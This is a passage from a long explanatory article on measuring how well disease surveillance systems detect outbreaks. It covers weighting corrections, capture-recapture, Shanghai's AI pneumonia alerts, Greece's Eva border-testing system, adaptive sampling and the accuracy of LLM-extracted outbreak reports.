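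The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few people's results. It would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% but would have reported 70% if the test had missed a single case.

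They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked only 10%, mostly those with high scores. The test's true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as uncertain as a study of 100 people in which doctors checked everyone. The corrected estimates were right on average, but they varied widely because each depended on a small number of missed cases.

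Weighting also requires the agency to know why each case was tested. If doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because they looked ill, cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. The usual assumption, called *missing at random*, is that the decision to test depended only on information in the records, such as the scan result. Newer corrections, including the resampling methods that Arifin and Yusof (2025) propose in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, also rely on this assumption. An agency can make it true by selecting audit cases with a random-number generator and recording the selection probability.

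Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of being tested. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged site-days, and eight of the ten misses, were at island beaches that samplers never visit and where the system raised no alerts. The agency could test all the other 7,415 unflagged site-days, find the other two misses and report a sensitivity of 98%. Giving more weight to the mainland results would add no information about the islands. The agency needs either to sample the islands occasionally or to state that its estimate covers only the mainland.

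Very small chances of testing can also make the estimate unreliable. Chicago's staff took only 3% of their samples at weekends, so each weekend sample would have had to represent many untested days, and one contaminated bottle could have changed the estimate greatly.

### Cheaper evidence about misses

An agency that can't afford 1,250 random tests can run a smaller audit that mostly tests the site-days where misses are most likely. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged site-days scored just below the alert threshold, and eight of the ten misses were among them. On average, testing 300 unflagged site-days at random would find 0.3 misses, while testing 250 near-threshold site-days and 50 others would find about two.

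Such an audit is a good way to learn whether the threshold is too high, but it is poor at ruling out contamination that the model didn't expect. If all 50 tests on the 8,415 low-scoring site-days found no contamination, up to 6% of those site-days, or about 490, could still be contaminated. The purely random audit limited the total to 94. A sewage spill on a dry day is the kind of event a model would score low, so an agency worried about spills should keep more of its audit random.

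Independent surveillance that already exists can reveal missed events at little extra cost. If staff sample a beach every Monday, whatever the model predicts, their results can include days without alerts. Medical records can similarly reveal cases missing from disease reports. *Public health informatics tools for dengue risk management* reports that estimates of Lyme disease from electronic health records were four to seven times as high as those from traditional surveillance. The records combined laboratory results, diagnosis codes and prescriptions, and some of the extra cases may have been people whom doctors treated for suspected Lyme disease. Even so, a gap that large suggests that traditional reporting missed most cases.

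A health department could spend even less by waiting to see whether an unflagged ward goes on to have an outbreak. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots that used similar follow-up. Of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Following up wards this way would reveal serious misses, but a small outbreak that ended unnoticed would count as no outbreak, so the system's sensitivity would look too high.

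Hospitals can also freeze what is left of each swab and test a random selection later, when the laboratory is quiet or a test for a newly discovered virus becomes available. Mixing samples into pools reduces the number of tests. If one sample in a thousand is positive, testing 1,250 samples in pools of ten takes 125 tests, plus ten to retest the samples in each positive pool, or about 140 in all. Mixing dilutes weak samples and storage can spoil them, so the laboratory should first check that known positives still test positive after both steps. Stored swabs also provide no information about patients who were never swabbed.

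### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and later checking what share of a second catch has marks. *Capture-recapture* applies the same idea to two lists of confirmed events:

estimated total = events on list A × events on list B / events on both lists

If an alert system found 40 outbreaks, doctors reported 30, and 24 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50. The system's sensitivity would be 80%.

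The formula assumes that an outbreak on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That was false in the earlier example of a region with 50 outbreaks, because large outbreaks were more likely to appear on each list. The system detected 40 outbreaks, including 28 of the 30 on the official list. Capture-recapture would estimate a total of 43 outbreaks and give the same inflated sensitivity of 93% as before, since both methods estimate sensitivity as the share of the official list that the system found.

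Other errors make the estimate too high. If two records of the same outbreak go unmatched because their names or dates differ, the overlap looks too small and the total too large. False alerts on the system's list also inflate the total, so staff have to confirm the alerts first. The lists must cover the same area and period and be compiled separately, so an official list based on the system's own alerts can't be used.

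A third list can help analysts see whether two of the lists tend to include the same events, but all three may leave out the same people. *Assessing the Quality of Reporting to China’s National TB Surveillance Systems* distinguishes under-reporting, in which a doctor diagnoses tuberculosis but the case is not reported to the surveillance system, from under-diagnosis, in which nobody makes the diagnosis. Comparing hospital records with a disease register can reveal under-reporting. It is much less effective at revealing under-diagnosis, because an undiagnosed patient may be on neither list.

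### Shanghai's 1,700 flagged patients

These problems arise at a large scale in China's hospital monitoring software, which more than 50,000 medical institutions now use. The national disease-control agency developed it to collect data automatically from hospitals' record systems. *如何更早发现不明原因肺炎？* (Liu, 2026), an article in China Youth Daily, describes how Shanghai uses these data to look for pneumonia of unknown cause. An AI system checks patients against more than 20 indicators, including signs of pneumonia, clusters in a household or workplace, and travel to an area with an outbreak. It can link relatives who live at the same address but went to different hospitals. When it finds a possible risk, it notifies the doctor and the disease-control authorities.

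Between October 2025 and September 2026, the system identified more than 220,000 cases of infectious pneumonia at over 400 Shanghai institutions. It flagged about 1,700 as potential public-health risks, and investigators ruled out pneumonia of unknown cause in every one. *用好“数智”技术 让传染病监测预警网更灵敏* (Gu, Xu and Li, 2026), a Xinhua report published five days before Liu's, gives the same total of pneumonia cases but only about 1,300 flagged patients. Gu, Xu and Li write that staff dealt with all of them within 24 hours. Liu writes that staff get a first laboratory result within 24 hours and take three days on average to finish the initial investigation. The figures may cover different stages of the work, but neither report explains the difference.

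The system flagged fewer than one pneumonia patient in a hundred, or about four or five a day for the whole city, which gives a useful idea of the workload. By contrast, when China simplified its manual reporting of unexplained pneumonia during the 2013 bird-flu outbreak, doctors reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years, and laboratories soon struggled to cope.

None of the 1,700 flags was a real event, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.2% for the PPV. A PPV this low may be acceptable for a hazard as serious as a new pandemic, since the city can evidently check every flag.

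They can't show the system's sensitivity. If no dangerous new infection reached Shanghai's hospitals that year, sensitivity to real events is undefined because there were none to detect. If one did, the patient could be among the roughly 218,000 whom the system didn't flag. An infection that spread quickly would probably have become obvious by now, but a few cases of bird flu caught from poultry and not passed on might have gone unnoticed. Liu calls the absence of an outbreak the hoped-for ending, and it is good for the city, but it also means the system hasn't been tested on a real outbreak.

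Neither report mentions any check of the unflagged patients, though officials may have made one without publishing it. The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration's 2025 surveillance rules, *传染病监测管理办法*, make the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention responsible for assessing the quality of surveillance, so it has the authority to do such a check.

A random audit alone would not be enough for such a rare hazard. If 300 of the unflagged patients tested negative, up to about 2,200 of the others could still be infected. Lowering that upper limit to ten would take about 65,000 negative tests. Shanghai would do better to combine a small random audit with tests on the sickest patients whose pneumonia has no known cause, and to add fictional patients to the records to check whether the system flags them, as evaluators do with artificial outbreaks.

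The city also has independent sources to compare with the system's flags. *上海市杨浦区 2024 年哨点医院急性呼吸道传染病病原体监测结果分析* (Qiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on hospitals in one district that sampled 2,514 patients in 2024 because of their symptoms. If such sampling now found a dangerous virus in a patient the AI system had not flagged, that would be a documented miss. But the laboratories identified a pathogen in only 46.5% of those patients. An audit would therefore find many unexplained illnesses, and its designers would have to decide in advance which of them count as events.

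### Better reporting and the 2016 audit

Other evaluations of hospital software in China measure whether doctors report the diseases they are supposed to report, which is easier. *Current status and issues of the national pre-positioned software* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 11 months before and after a hospital in Shandong installed the national software. The share of cases that initially went unreported fell from 11.1% to 1.7%. This is a real improvement for known diseases such as hepatitis, where a diagnosis or a positive test shows that a report is due, but a new disease has neither.

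A rise in reports is weaker evidence. *Integrating hospital information systems into foodborne disease surveillance* (Xie, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that reports of foodborne disease in Shenzhen rose by 24.8% in the year after the city began extracting them automatically from hospital records. But they rose by 161% in one district and fell by 44% in another. The fall could mean that busy doctors dismissed the prompts, or that the new system removed duplicates. Without a separate check of patients' records, nobody can tell how many cases either district missed.

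Researchers made such a check in 2016, before the software existed. Xiang, Song and colleagues placed a trained officer in each of two hospitals in Anhui province for three months (*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, 2019). The officers reviewed 2,619 admissions for respiratory infection and found 335 patients who met the official definition of pneumonia of unknown cause. Doctors had reported none of them to the national system. In interviews about these cases, the most common explanation was that the doctor hadn't known the system existed.

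The audit measured reporting well but gave less information about dangerous infections. Laboratories tested 311 of the patients and found seasonal influenza in 18 and bird flu in none. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of such patients could have had bird flu. Xiang and colleagues estimate that hundreds of thousands of patients a year would meet the definition across China. One percent of them would be thousands of people, although two hospitals can't represent the country. The laboratories tested these swabs only for influenza, so they would have missed a new coronavirus.

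About 20% of the patients the officers interviewed had recently been near animals such as poultry or pigs, but only 6% of the medical records mentioned animal exposure. For contact with people who had similar symptoms, the figures were 19% and 5%. Software can find neighbours and relatives from their addresses, as Shanghai's does, but it can't detect exposures that doctors didn't record. An audit that relied on the same records would miss them too, so auditors need to interview some of the unflagged patients.

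## Sharing scarce tests among places and people

Shanghai can check every patient its software flags, but many programmes have far more candidates than tests. They must choose which places or people to test, and the results of earlier tests may be the only data they have to guide that choice.

A programme that tests only where the predicted risk is highest can miss a rise in infections elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 travellers arrive at a border each day from country A, where 1% are infected, and another 1,000 from country B, where 0.2% are. With 1,000 tests a day, staff who test everyone from A and nobody from B find 10 of the 12 infections, which is the best they can expect. Then the infection rate among travellers from B rises to 3%. Staff still find 10 infections a day, so the programme's own results don't show that 30 infected travellers from B now enter untested each day.

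If the programme moved 100 tests from A to B, it would detect about 0.8 fewer infections a day while B was safe. After the rise, those 100 tests would find about three infections a day instead of one every five days, and staff would probably notice within a day or two.

Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler who has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them. *Exploitation* means using tests where the known risk is highest, and *exploration* means using some where the model's predictions are uncertain, to improve later decisions. The beach manager in an earlier section valued a test only for its effect on that day's decision, but a bandit method also includes the result's value for future decisions.

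Testing programs can explore in several standard ways. An *epsilon-greedy* rule sends a fixed share of tests, such as 10%, to random places and the rest to the places with the highest estimated risk. An *upper confidence bound* rule ranks places by the top of the plausible range for their risk, which moves uncertain places up the list. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible risk value at random for each place and tests the places with the highest draws.

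Hazards change, so old results become less useful and exploration must continue. The simplest way to do this is a fixed rotation. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), a general study that isn't about health, compared a rotation with a bandit rule for choosing where to explore. The bandit rule detected about 6% to 24% more changes, but the two methods had almost the same overall losses in the main comparison. An agency without a statistician could reasonably start with a rotation.

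### How Eva chose whom to test

In summer 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough tests for about one in six arriving households. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe Eva, the system they built with the government to decide whom to test. It ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November, mainly to find infected travellers without symptoms.

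Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person completing the form, and the date and place of entry. The designers left out occupation, which might have improved the predictions, because they considered the question too invasive. At the height of the season, Eva processed about 42,000 forms and assigned about 5,300 tests a day.

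Eva first sorted travellers into types. Using every combination of answers would have produced more than 500,000 types, most of them with no test results, so Eva started with one type per country. Once a week it analysed the last 14 days of results with a LASSO regression, which discards inputs that add little. For example, if travellers from Madrid tested positive more often than expected for Spain, Eva split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid".

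The next step was to estimate how common infection was in each type. Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so the raw positive rate was very unreliable for types with few tests. In data from late August, its typical error was about 1.8 percentage points, nine times the typical infection rate. Assuming that nobody was infected would have been more accurate. Eva instead used *empirical Bayes*, which pulls each type's rate towards the average for similar types:

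estimate = (*S* × average rate + positives) / (*S* + tests)

*S* works like a number of imaginary tests, at the average rate, added to each type's results. Eva calculated both *S* and the average from recent results, separately for countries under different levels of travel restriction. Suppose the average is 0.2% and *S* is 300. A type with one positive in 50 tests and a type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests both have a raw rate of 2%, but the estimate is about 0.5% for the first and 1.9% for the second, because the second has far more real tests than imaginary ones.

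Eva then gave each type a score called an *optimistic Gittins index*, which rises with both the estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about it. The index is the value of *λ* that satisfies:

*λ* = (1 − *γ*) × estimated rate + *γ* × average of max(*r*, *λ*)

Here *r* ranges over the plausible infection rates for that type, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future benefits count. The formula takes a maximum because staff can stop testing a type that turns out to be safe but can keep testing one that turns out to be risky. Suppose one type is known to have a rate of 0.4%. Another has an 80% chance of being at 0.1% and a 20% chance of being at 1.1%, so its estimated rate is only 0.3%. With *γ* at 0.5, the first type's index is 0.40% and the second's is 0.43%, so the next test goes to the second.

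Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results, and Eva had to plan each day's tests before the day began. If Eva had ignored pending results, an uncertain type would have stayed at the top of the list all day and received far too many tests. Eva therefore updated its estimates as if each assigned test had already returned its expected result. For a type with an estimated rate of 0.3%, each test counted as 0.003 of a positive and 0.997 of a negative. This left the estimate unchanged but narrowed the range around it, so the index fell and the next test could go to another type.

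In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues recalculated the plan for 1 September without this allowance. The recalculated plan would have tested more than half the travellers of a type with 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of a type with 2.89 per 1,000. With the allowance, the plan tested nearly all travellers of the riskier type and very few of the safer one.

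Eva's designers also widened its uncertainty ranges so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests every 14 days. They say this is roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1% "with high probability", which is somewhat overstated. If staff treated two or more positives in 500 tests as a warning, they would catch the riskier type about 71% of the time and wrongly suspect the safer one about 9% of the time.

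Each port had its own supply of tests. After choosing a type, Eva assigned the test to the port with the most left, which saved tests at small ports for rare types. Within each type and port, it picked travellers at random. They gave a sample and isolated themselves until the result arrived. Laboratories tested the samples in pools of five. Travellers who tested positive went into quarantine, and Eva used the results to update its next estimates.

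After a surge in August, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a plan based only on the highest estimated risk would have skipped. Some officials thought these exploratory tests wasteful until the designers showed them a chart of the uncertainty ranges, in which a type of traveller with a moderate estimate and a wide range could actually be high-risk. Most exploratory tests went to types with medium risk, so they reduced the number of infections found by fairly little. On average, the estimated infection rate among tested travellers was about 20% lower than it would have been without exploration.

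The need to explain the system also affected which model the designers chose. When they trained a gradient-boosted model, a common and usually accurate kind of machine learning, adding one invented positive test from one country cut another country's estimate by 81% and multiplied a third country's by six. Officials were using the estimates to help set travel rules, and a rule that depended on one unrelated traveller would have been hard to defend.

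### What the 1.85 figure measures

Bastani and colleagues compared the infections Eva found with estimates of what other rules would have found using the same number of tests. A ratio of 1.85 means Eva found 85% more infections than the estimate for the other rule.

| Alternative rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Test travellers at random | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Test in proportion to their country's cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
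| Test in proportion to its deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Test in proportion to its share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

The advantage shrank in October because fewer tourists came and Greece could test 31% of arrivals instead of 18%. If a country could test everyone, it would find the same infections whichever rule it used.

The researchers calculated these figures with inverse-probability weighting rather than from a randomised trial, because Greece never ran the alternatives. Suppose Eva tested 80% of one type of traveller and found eight infections, and tested 5% of another type and found one. Random testing of 20% of all travellers would have found about a quarter as many infections in the first type, or two, and about four times as many in the second, or four. Eva's total of nine would be 1.5 times the six found by random testing.

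The method suits Eva unusually well because Eva picked travellers at random within each type and port, so the researchers could calculate each type's chance of being tested from the records. Border agents chose only 0.6% of arrivals at their own discretion, and the analysis excludes those travellers.

As usual with this weighting, the results are least reliable for rarely tested types. The researchers dropped the most extreme 2.5% of weights from both sides of the comparison, a common way to stabilise such estimates. But random testing would have gained most in those groups, so leaving them out may slightly favour Eva.

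The margins of error are also wide. The researchers estimate that random testing would have found 54.1% as many infections as Eva at the peak, plus or minus 8.7 points. If that margin is one standard error, the 95% interval for the 1.85 ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. In October, the intervals for all three rules based on published figures would include no advantage.

The paper omits the number of infections to protect anonymity. At about 5,300 tests a day, with one or two positives per 1,000, Eva would have found roughly five to ten infected travellers a day, while random testing would have found three to six. The number of infections this prevented inside Greece is unknown.

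Rules based on published figures may have done worse because those figures did not represent travellers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta suggest that tourists were younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people their countries were testing. Published case counts also typically lagged nine days behind infections among travellers. Four models that used only published figures to identify high-risk countries had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52, no better than guessing. However, the models were scored against Eva's own estimates, so errors in those estimates would have lowered any model's score.

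Eva's estimates also helped officials decide which countries' travellers should need a negative test before departure. Officials acted nine days earlier than published figures would have allowed, and the researchers estimate that this kept out additional infected travellers, equal to about 7% of those Eva found. This estimate depends on a model of how many infected travellers would otherwise have come.

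### Testing next to known hot spots

Eva's estimates did not account for which places were next to each other. When a disease spreads locally, a rise in one town is a reason to test the next town. In October 2026, Xiao, Presanis and colleagues simulated this situation in *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance of Infectious Diseases Under Limited Sampling Capacity*. Their invented region is a square grid of 169 sites, each with 100,000 people and one wave of infection. In the main comparison, a team can visit 35 sites a week and test 2,000 people at each. A site counts as having an outbreak when more than 10% of its people are infected.

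Each week a Bayesian model uses recent results from a site and its neighbours to calculate a risk score:

risk score of site *i* = Pr(*p* > *δ* | results so far)

Here *p* is next week's infection rate at the site and *δ* is the 10% limit. The score is therefore the probability that the site will be above the limit, so it can rank sites differently than their predicted infection rates would. If the errors follow a bell curve, a site predicted at 8% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points has a 31% chance of being above 10%, while a site predicted at 9% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point has only a 2% chance.

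The researchers tried five adaptive rules that choose sites at random but give riskier sites better odds. The first uses only the risk score. The second reserves 10% of the selection probability for sites not visited recently. The third and fourth reserve that 10% for sites next to hot spots, using either the average or the highest score among a site's neighbours. The fifth combines risk and time since the last visit with a guaranteed minimum chance that is higher beside a hot spot.

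The rule based on average neighbours ranks sites for exploration by this formula:

frontier score = (neighbours' average − own score) × neighbours' average

A site's frontier score is zero if its own risk score is at least as high as its neighbours' average. A site with a risk score of 10% whose neighbours average 60% gets a frontier score of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If its neighbours average 20%, it gets 0.02. A site at 60% whose neighbours also average 60% gets zero, since its own risk already gives it a good chance of a visit.

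| Rule | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first two weeks | Average delay, detected outbreaks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and average neighbour | 81.9% | 59.6% | 1.0 weeks |
| Risk and highest neighbour | 81.3% | 59.2% | 1.0 weeks |
| Risk only | 79.1% | 53.7% | 1.2 weeks |
| Risk and time since last visit | 78.4% | 49.6% | 1.4 weeks |
| Risk, time and guaranteed minimum | 78.0% | 50.1% | 1.3 weeks |
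| Random sites | 64.9% | 35.1% | 1.8 weeks |
| Same 35 sites every week | 20.5% | 20.5% | 0.1 weeks |

The fixed sites have the shortest average delay and by far the worst detection rate. They make up 21% of the network, and staff there notice nearly every local outbreak at once because they test every week. Outbreaks elsewhere go undetected, and the average delay excludes them. If missed outbreaks counted as infinitely late, the median delay would be infinite for the fixed sites and one week for the best rule. Fixed sites are still useful for tracking long-term trends because the same places supply comparable data every week.

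Choosing sites by predicted risk raises detection by 14 percentage points over choosing them at random, which is most of the total improvement. Looking next to hot spots adds less than three more points, but it also finds outbreaks sooner. Returning to neglected sites didn't help in this simulation. Xiao and colleagues didn't test a purely greedy rule, which always visits the 35 sites with the highest scores. The results don't show how much such a rule would miss, because even the "risk only" rule gives every site some chance of a visit.

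With only 25 sites a week, the neighbour rules still detected about 71% of outbreaks, more than random selection did with 35.

The simulation suits the neighbour rules because its infections spread mainly within a site and to adjacent ones. A disease that arrived by plane could appear far from any known hot spot. The simulated programme also uses 70,000 tests a week, nearly twice as many as Greece did at its peak, and 2,000 tests are usually enough to tell whether a site is above 10%. A team with 50 tests per site would make many more mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't examined smaller or unequal testing capacities.

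### Letting uncertainty set the number of tests

Both Eva and the simulated programme start with a fixed supply of tests. A health agency may instead need to know how many to pay for. Manathunga, Osgood and colleagues (2026), in *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance*, answer that question for repeated surveys, such as a weekly estimate of how many people have antibodies from a past infection. Their procedure is:

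1. Use an epidemic model, updated with every result so far, to predict the range of possible infection levels in the next round.
2. Pick a possible sample size and simulate many sets of results that the survey might produce.
3. For each simulated set, work out how wide the 90% range around the new estimate would be.
4. Choose the smallest sample size for which at least 90% of those ranges are narrow enough.

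In symbols, the agency looks for the smallest *n* such that:

Pr(*W*(*n*) ≤ *w*) ≥ 0.9

Here *W*(*n*) is the width of the range after *n* samples, and *w* is the widest range the agency will accept. When earlier results have already narrowed the range of likely answers, a small survey is enough.

The first simulation tested the procedure with a correct model. Infection levels became more volatile in two of the 12 rounds, and the model accounted for this in advance. The average sample size rose from 45 in ordinary rounds to 143 in the volatile ones. The ranges met the target width of 10 percentage points 97.0% of the time, almost exactly as often as the model predicted.

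In the second simulation, the transmission rate suddenly rose by 55%, and the model was given no advance information about the change. The ranges met the target width of 5 points 98.8% of the time before the change, 89.4% in the five rounds that began with it, and 96.5% afterwards. The 89.4% is very close to the 90% the researchers had asked for. The more serious problem is that the model kept predicting a 96% chance of meeting the target, because it calculated that chance on the assumption that no such jump could happen. A manager relying on this prediction would have been overconfident just when the epidemic was hardest to follow.

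The procedure runs many simulated epidemics side by side and gives more weight to those that fit the data. After the change, far fewer of them fitted well, which could have given staff some warning. The ranges also contained the true value less often in those rounds.

The average sample size rose from 89 to 359 after the transmission rate changed. Much of this rise would have happened even if the procedure had not responded to the unexpected change, because the share of people with antibodies was moving towards 50%, where any survey needs the most samples. Manathunga and colleagues checked this by comparing their procedure with a rule that used the true share but ignored earlier rounds. Their procedure used about 63% as many samples as that rule before the change, 62% just after it, and 44% once the model had learned the new transmission rate.

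In a replay on real specimens from Canadian blood donors, collected in four regions between March 2021 and November 2023, the procedure used 128,156 of the 871,591 specimens that the blood service had tested. It met a target width of 10 points in 94% of the weekly regional surveys.

The blood service had chosen its sample sizes for other purposes, so Canada could not necessarily have saved 85% of its tests. It would be fairer to compare the procedure with a fixed sample of about 255 per region per week, which was the procedure's average. In 59% of the surveys, the procedure used its minimum of 130. The researchers also tuned some settings on the same historical data, so the replay doesn't show how well those settings would work on new data.

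### Three aims and three levels of evidence

| | Eva | Xiao and colleagues | Manathunga and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which travellers to test | Which sites to visit | How many samples to take |
| Aim | Find the most infections at the border | Detect the most outbreaks, soon after they start | Reach a set precision with the fewest samples |
| Evidence outside simulation | Nearly three months of live use, with weighted estimates of the benefit | None | Replay on stored specimens |

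The methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose 5% of travellers from one region are infected, and thousands of recent results leave little doubt about that figure. Eva would assign these travellers as many tests as possible, because each test has a good chance of finding an infection. A survey designed to estimate the infection rate precisely would need only a few more samples. An agency therefore has to decide whether it wants to find infections or measure how common they are before it can choose a method.

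The evidence for Eva is the strongest because the system directed real tests, but it covers one country and one season and comes from the system's designers. A health department could get better evidence by alternating weeks of targeted and random testing, or by randomly assigning each method to different clinics. It would then learn directly how many more infections the targeted tests found.

### Groups tested more and less often

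Testing by risk treats people differently even when it works as intended. Suppose the border in the opening example gives 900 tests to travellers from country A and 100 to those from B. An infected traveller then has a 90% chance of being found if they come from A, but only 10% if they come from B. Nine in ten healthy travellers from A also have to isolate while they wait for a result, compared with one in ten from B. Giving each country 500 tests would equalise the chance of detection and the burden of isolation, but staff would find about six infections a day instead of nine. Officials should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to the software.

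Eva never created a type based on age or gender, although its forms asked for both. The designers think these details didn't help predict results because only one person per household gave them, so the lack of such types doesn't show that risk was the same for everyone. Leaving income and ethnicity off the form doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because region of origin can be closely linked to either.

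Two travellers from the same town could also have very different chances of being tested if they entered Greece through ports with different testing capacities. On one day, the lowest-risk type of traveller received many tests because those travellers arrived at a port with unusually high capacity.

Empirical Bayes can make a small, high-risk group look safer than it is. In the earlier example, it cut the estimate for a type with one positive in 50 tests from 2% to 0.5%. That is sensible on average, but the estimate would be much too low if the true rate was 2%. Eva's minimum of 500 tests applied only to types with enough arrivals, so it didn't protect the smallest ones. An agency could set a separate minimum for small groups, such as a fixed share of their arrivals.

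Unequal testing also distorts the public record. If two groups have the same infection rate but staff test one five times as often, that group will have about five times as many recorded infections. Officials can reduce the risk of unfair blame by publishing the number of tests and the positive rate for each group.

But publishing results for very small groups can reveal who was infected. Bastani and colleagues give the example of a day when only one woman in her thirties travels from Gozo, in Malta. Anyone with the passenger list could work out her test result, even if the data didn't include her name. Combining results from several weeks or neighbouring regions would protect her, but could hide a short outbreak in a small place.

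A precision target favors small regions more than a target for infections found does, because a survey's precision depends mostly on how many people it samples, not on how many live in the region. In the Canadian replay, each region supplied between 27,000 and 34,000 specimens, although the blood service had tested five times as many in Ontario as in the Atlantic provinces. The Atlantic provinces still met the precision target less often, 88% of the time compared with 97% in Ontario, and in 24 of 124 weeks the procedure required more specimens than they had. Collecting more specimens in small regions would help, but people who never give blood would still be missing from the samples in every region.

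## Checking alerts that language models draw from text

News reports can draw attention to an outbreak in a place where no agency is testing. Some developers now use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read these reports. An LLM can work in many languages and doesn't need a separate rule for every way of describing an illness, but it can turn an ordinary article into a false alert.

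### From an article to an alert

| Step | What the system does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Searches news sites and official pages for disease terms | Misses places with little online news |
| Filter | Discards articles that aren't about a current outbreak | Keeps a story about egg prices or drops a real report |
| Extract | Records the disease, place, date and number of cases | Treats an old outbreak as new, picks the wrong town or invents a count |
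| Merge | Groups articles about the same event | Counts one rumour many times or combines two outbreaks |
| Score | Rates the risk | Ranks a minor but widely reported event above a serious one |

In *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza*, Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues measured some of these errors. They collected 85,381 articles about bird flu in 28 European countries, published between January 2021 and January 2026. The LLM Qwen 2.5 kept 43,416 of them as relevant. One expert labelled a random sample of 400 articles to check the model's output. In the results below, precision is the share of the model's answers that were right, and recall is the share of the expert's answers that the model found.

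| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the article is relevant | 80% | 90% |
| Country | 92% | 83% |
| Date of the event, within a day | 92% | 83% |
| Town and region | 73% | 52% |
| Type of event | 67% | 67% |
| Species | 66% | 58% |

If the sample is representative, about 8,700 of the articles the model kept were irrelevant. The poor result for location matters most to an investigator, who can do little with an alert that names only a country. If errors in location and date were unrelated, the model would get both right for at most 43% of relevant articles.

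The sample output in Paudyal and colleagues' paper appears to contain an error. The model labelled a French article a "wild warning", the category for deaths among wild birds, but the article was about bird flu raising the price of feed for an animal charity in Grimaud. The researchers had allowed only three categories (wild-bird warnings, farm outbreaks and policy changes) to stop the model from creating others. Adding a "none of these" category would give the model a suitable label for an article about prices.

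An old outbreak can look new if a website reposts a story under today's date. The model interprets "last Tuesday" relative to the publication date, so it would date the outbreak to last week. This model didn't extract case counts. When an LLM does, a developer can catch invented counts by requiring it to copy the sentence that contains each number, then using ordinary software to confirm that the sentence is in the article. Staff still have to check what the number means, since a total for the year can be mistaken for this week's cases.

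Merging is difficult because one news-agency story can appear on forty websites. Paudyal and colleagues removed duplicates by web address, which would keep all forty copies. Counting separate outbreaks is also hard in more carefully written text. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested an LLM system on scientific papers. The system's outbreak counts had a precision of 83% and a recall of 100% for Lassa fever, but only 49% and 45% for Zika.

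Repeated reports can also affect the risk score. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses invented team chats to test how language models weigh one analyst's well-documented estimate against figures that colleagues have passed on. An agency could run a similar test on its own system by entering one article alone, then the same article with ten rewritten copies. The copies shouldn't raise the risk score.

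### The Joint Research Centre's studies

In August 2026, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre publicised exploratory research on using AI to combine scattered information about outbreaks. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports that AI can help do this faster than manual review, but that human oversight is essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

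*The Digital Health Perspectives*, the centre's July 2026 report on work that began in early 2024, warns that LLMs can invent facts, that their knowledge is slow to update, and that it is hard to see how they reach an answer. It also warns that gaps in the data could worsen health inequalities and that LLMs could amplify medical misinformation. It concludes that people must keep ultimate responsibility.

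Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, describe one of the centre's systems, which reads the outbreak reports that WHO publishes:

1. Each day, software collects new reports. If a report is longer than about 6,000 words, an LLM summarises it in pieces first.
2. Three LLMs separately extract the disease, country, date, cases and deaths. Their instructions tell them not to invent anything and to answer "None" if a detail is missing.
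3. Software groups different names for the same thing, such as dengue and breakbone fever.
4. The system takes a majority vote on each detail. If the models extract 15, 17 and 15 cases, it records 15.

Voting protects best against errors that the models don't share. If each model gave a wrong count 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two would be wrong in about 3% of reports. But two of the three models are versions of Mistral. If those two always made the same mistakes, they would outvote the third and the error rate would stay at 10%.

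WHO's reports are also much easier to extract information from than local news, because WHO has already checked and edited them. The system can still lose useful detail. In one example, the report places a Nipah virus outbreak in the Indian state of Kerala, but the extracted record gives only "India". An alert system that merged events by disease, country and week could combine outbreaks in two distant states.

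A small randomised trial in Japan compared model-assisted with manual work in more detail, although it used scientific papers about mpox. Ishikane and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, had five reviewers complete 20 extraction tasks. The average time was 27.5 minutes with help from OpenAI's o3 model and 34.5 minutes without it. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the 95% interval ran from 1.5 minutes slower to 17.3 minutes faster with the model, so the trial didn't clearly show that it saved time.

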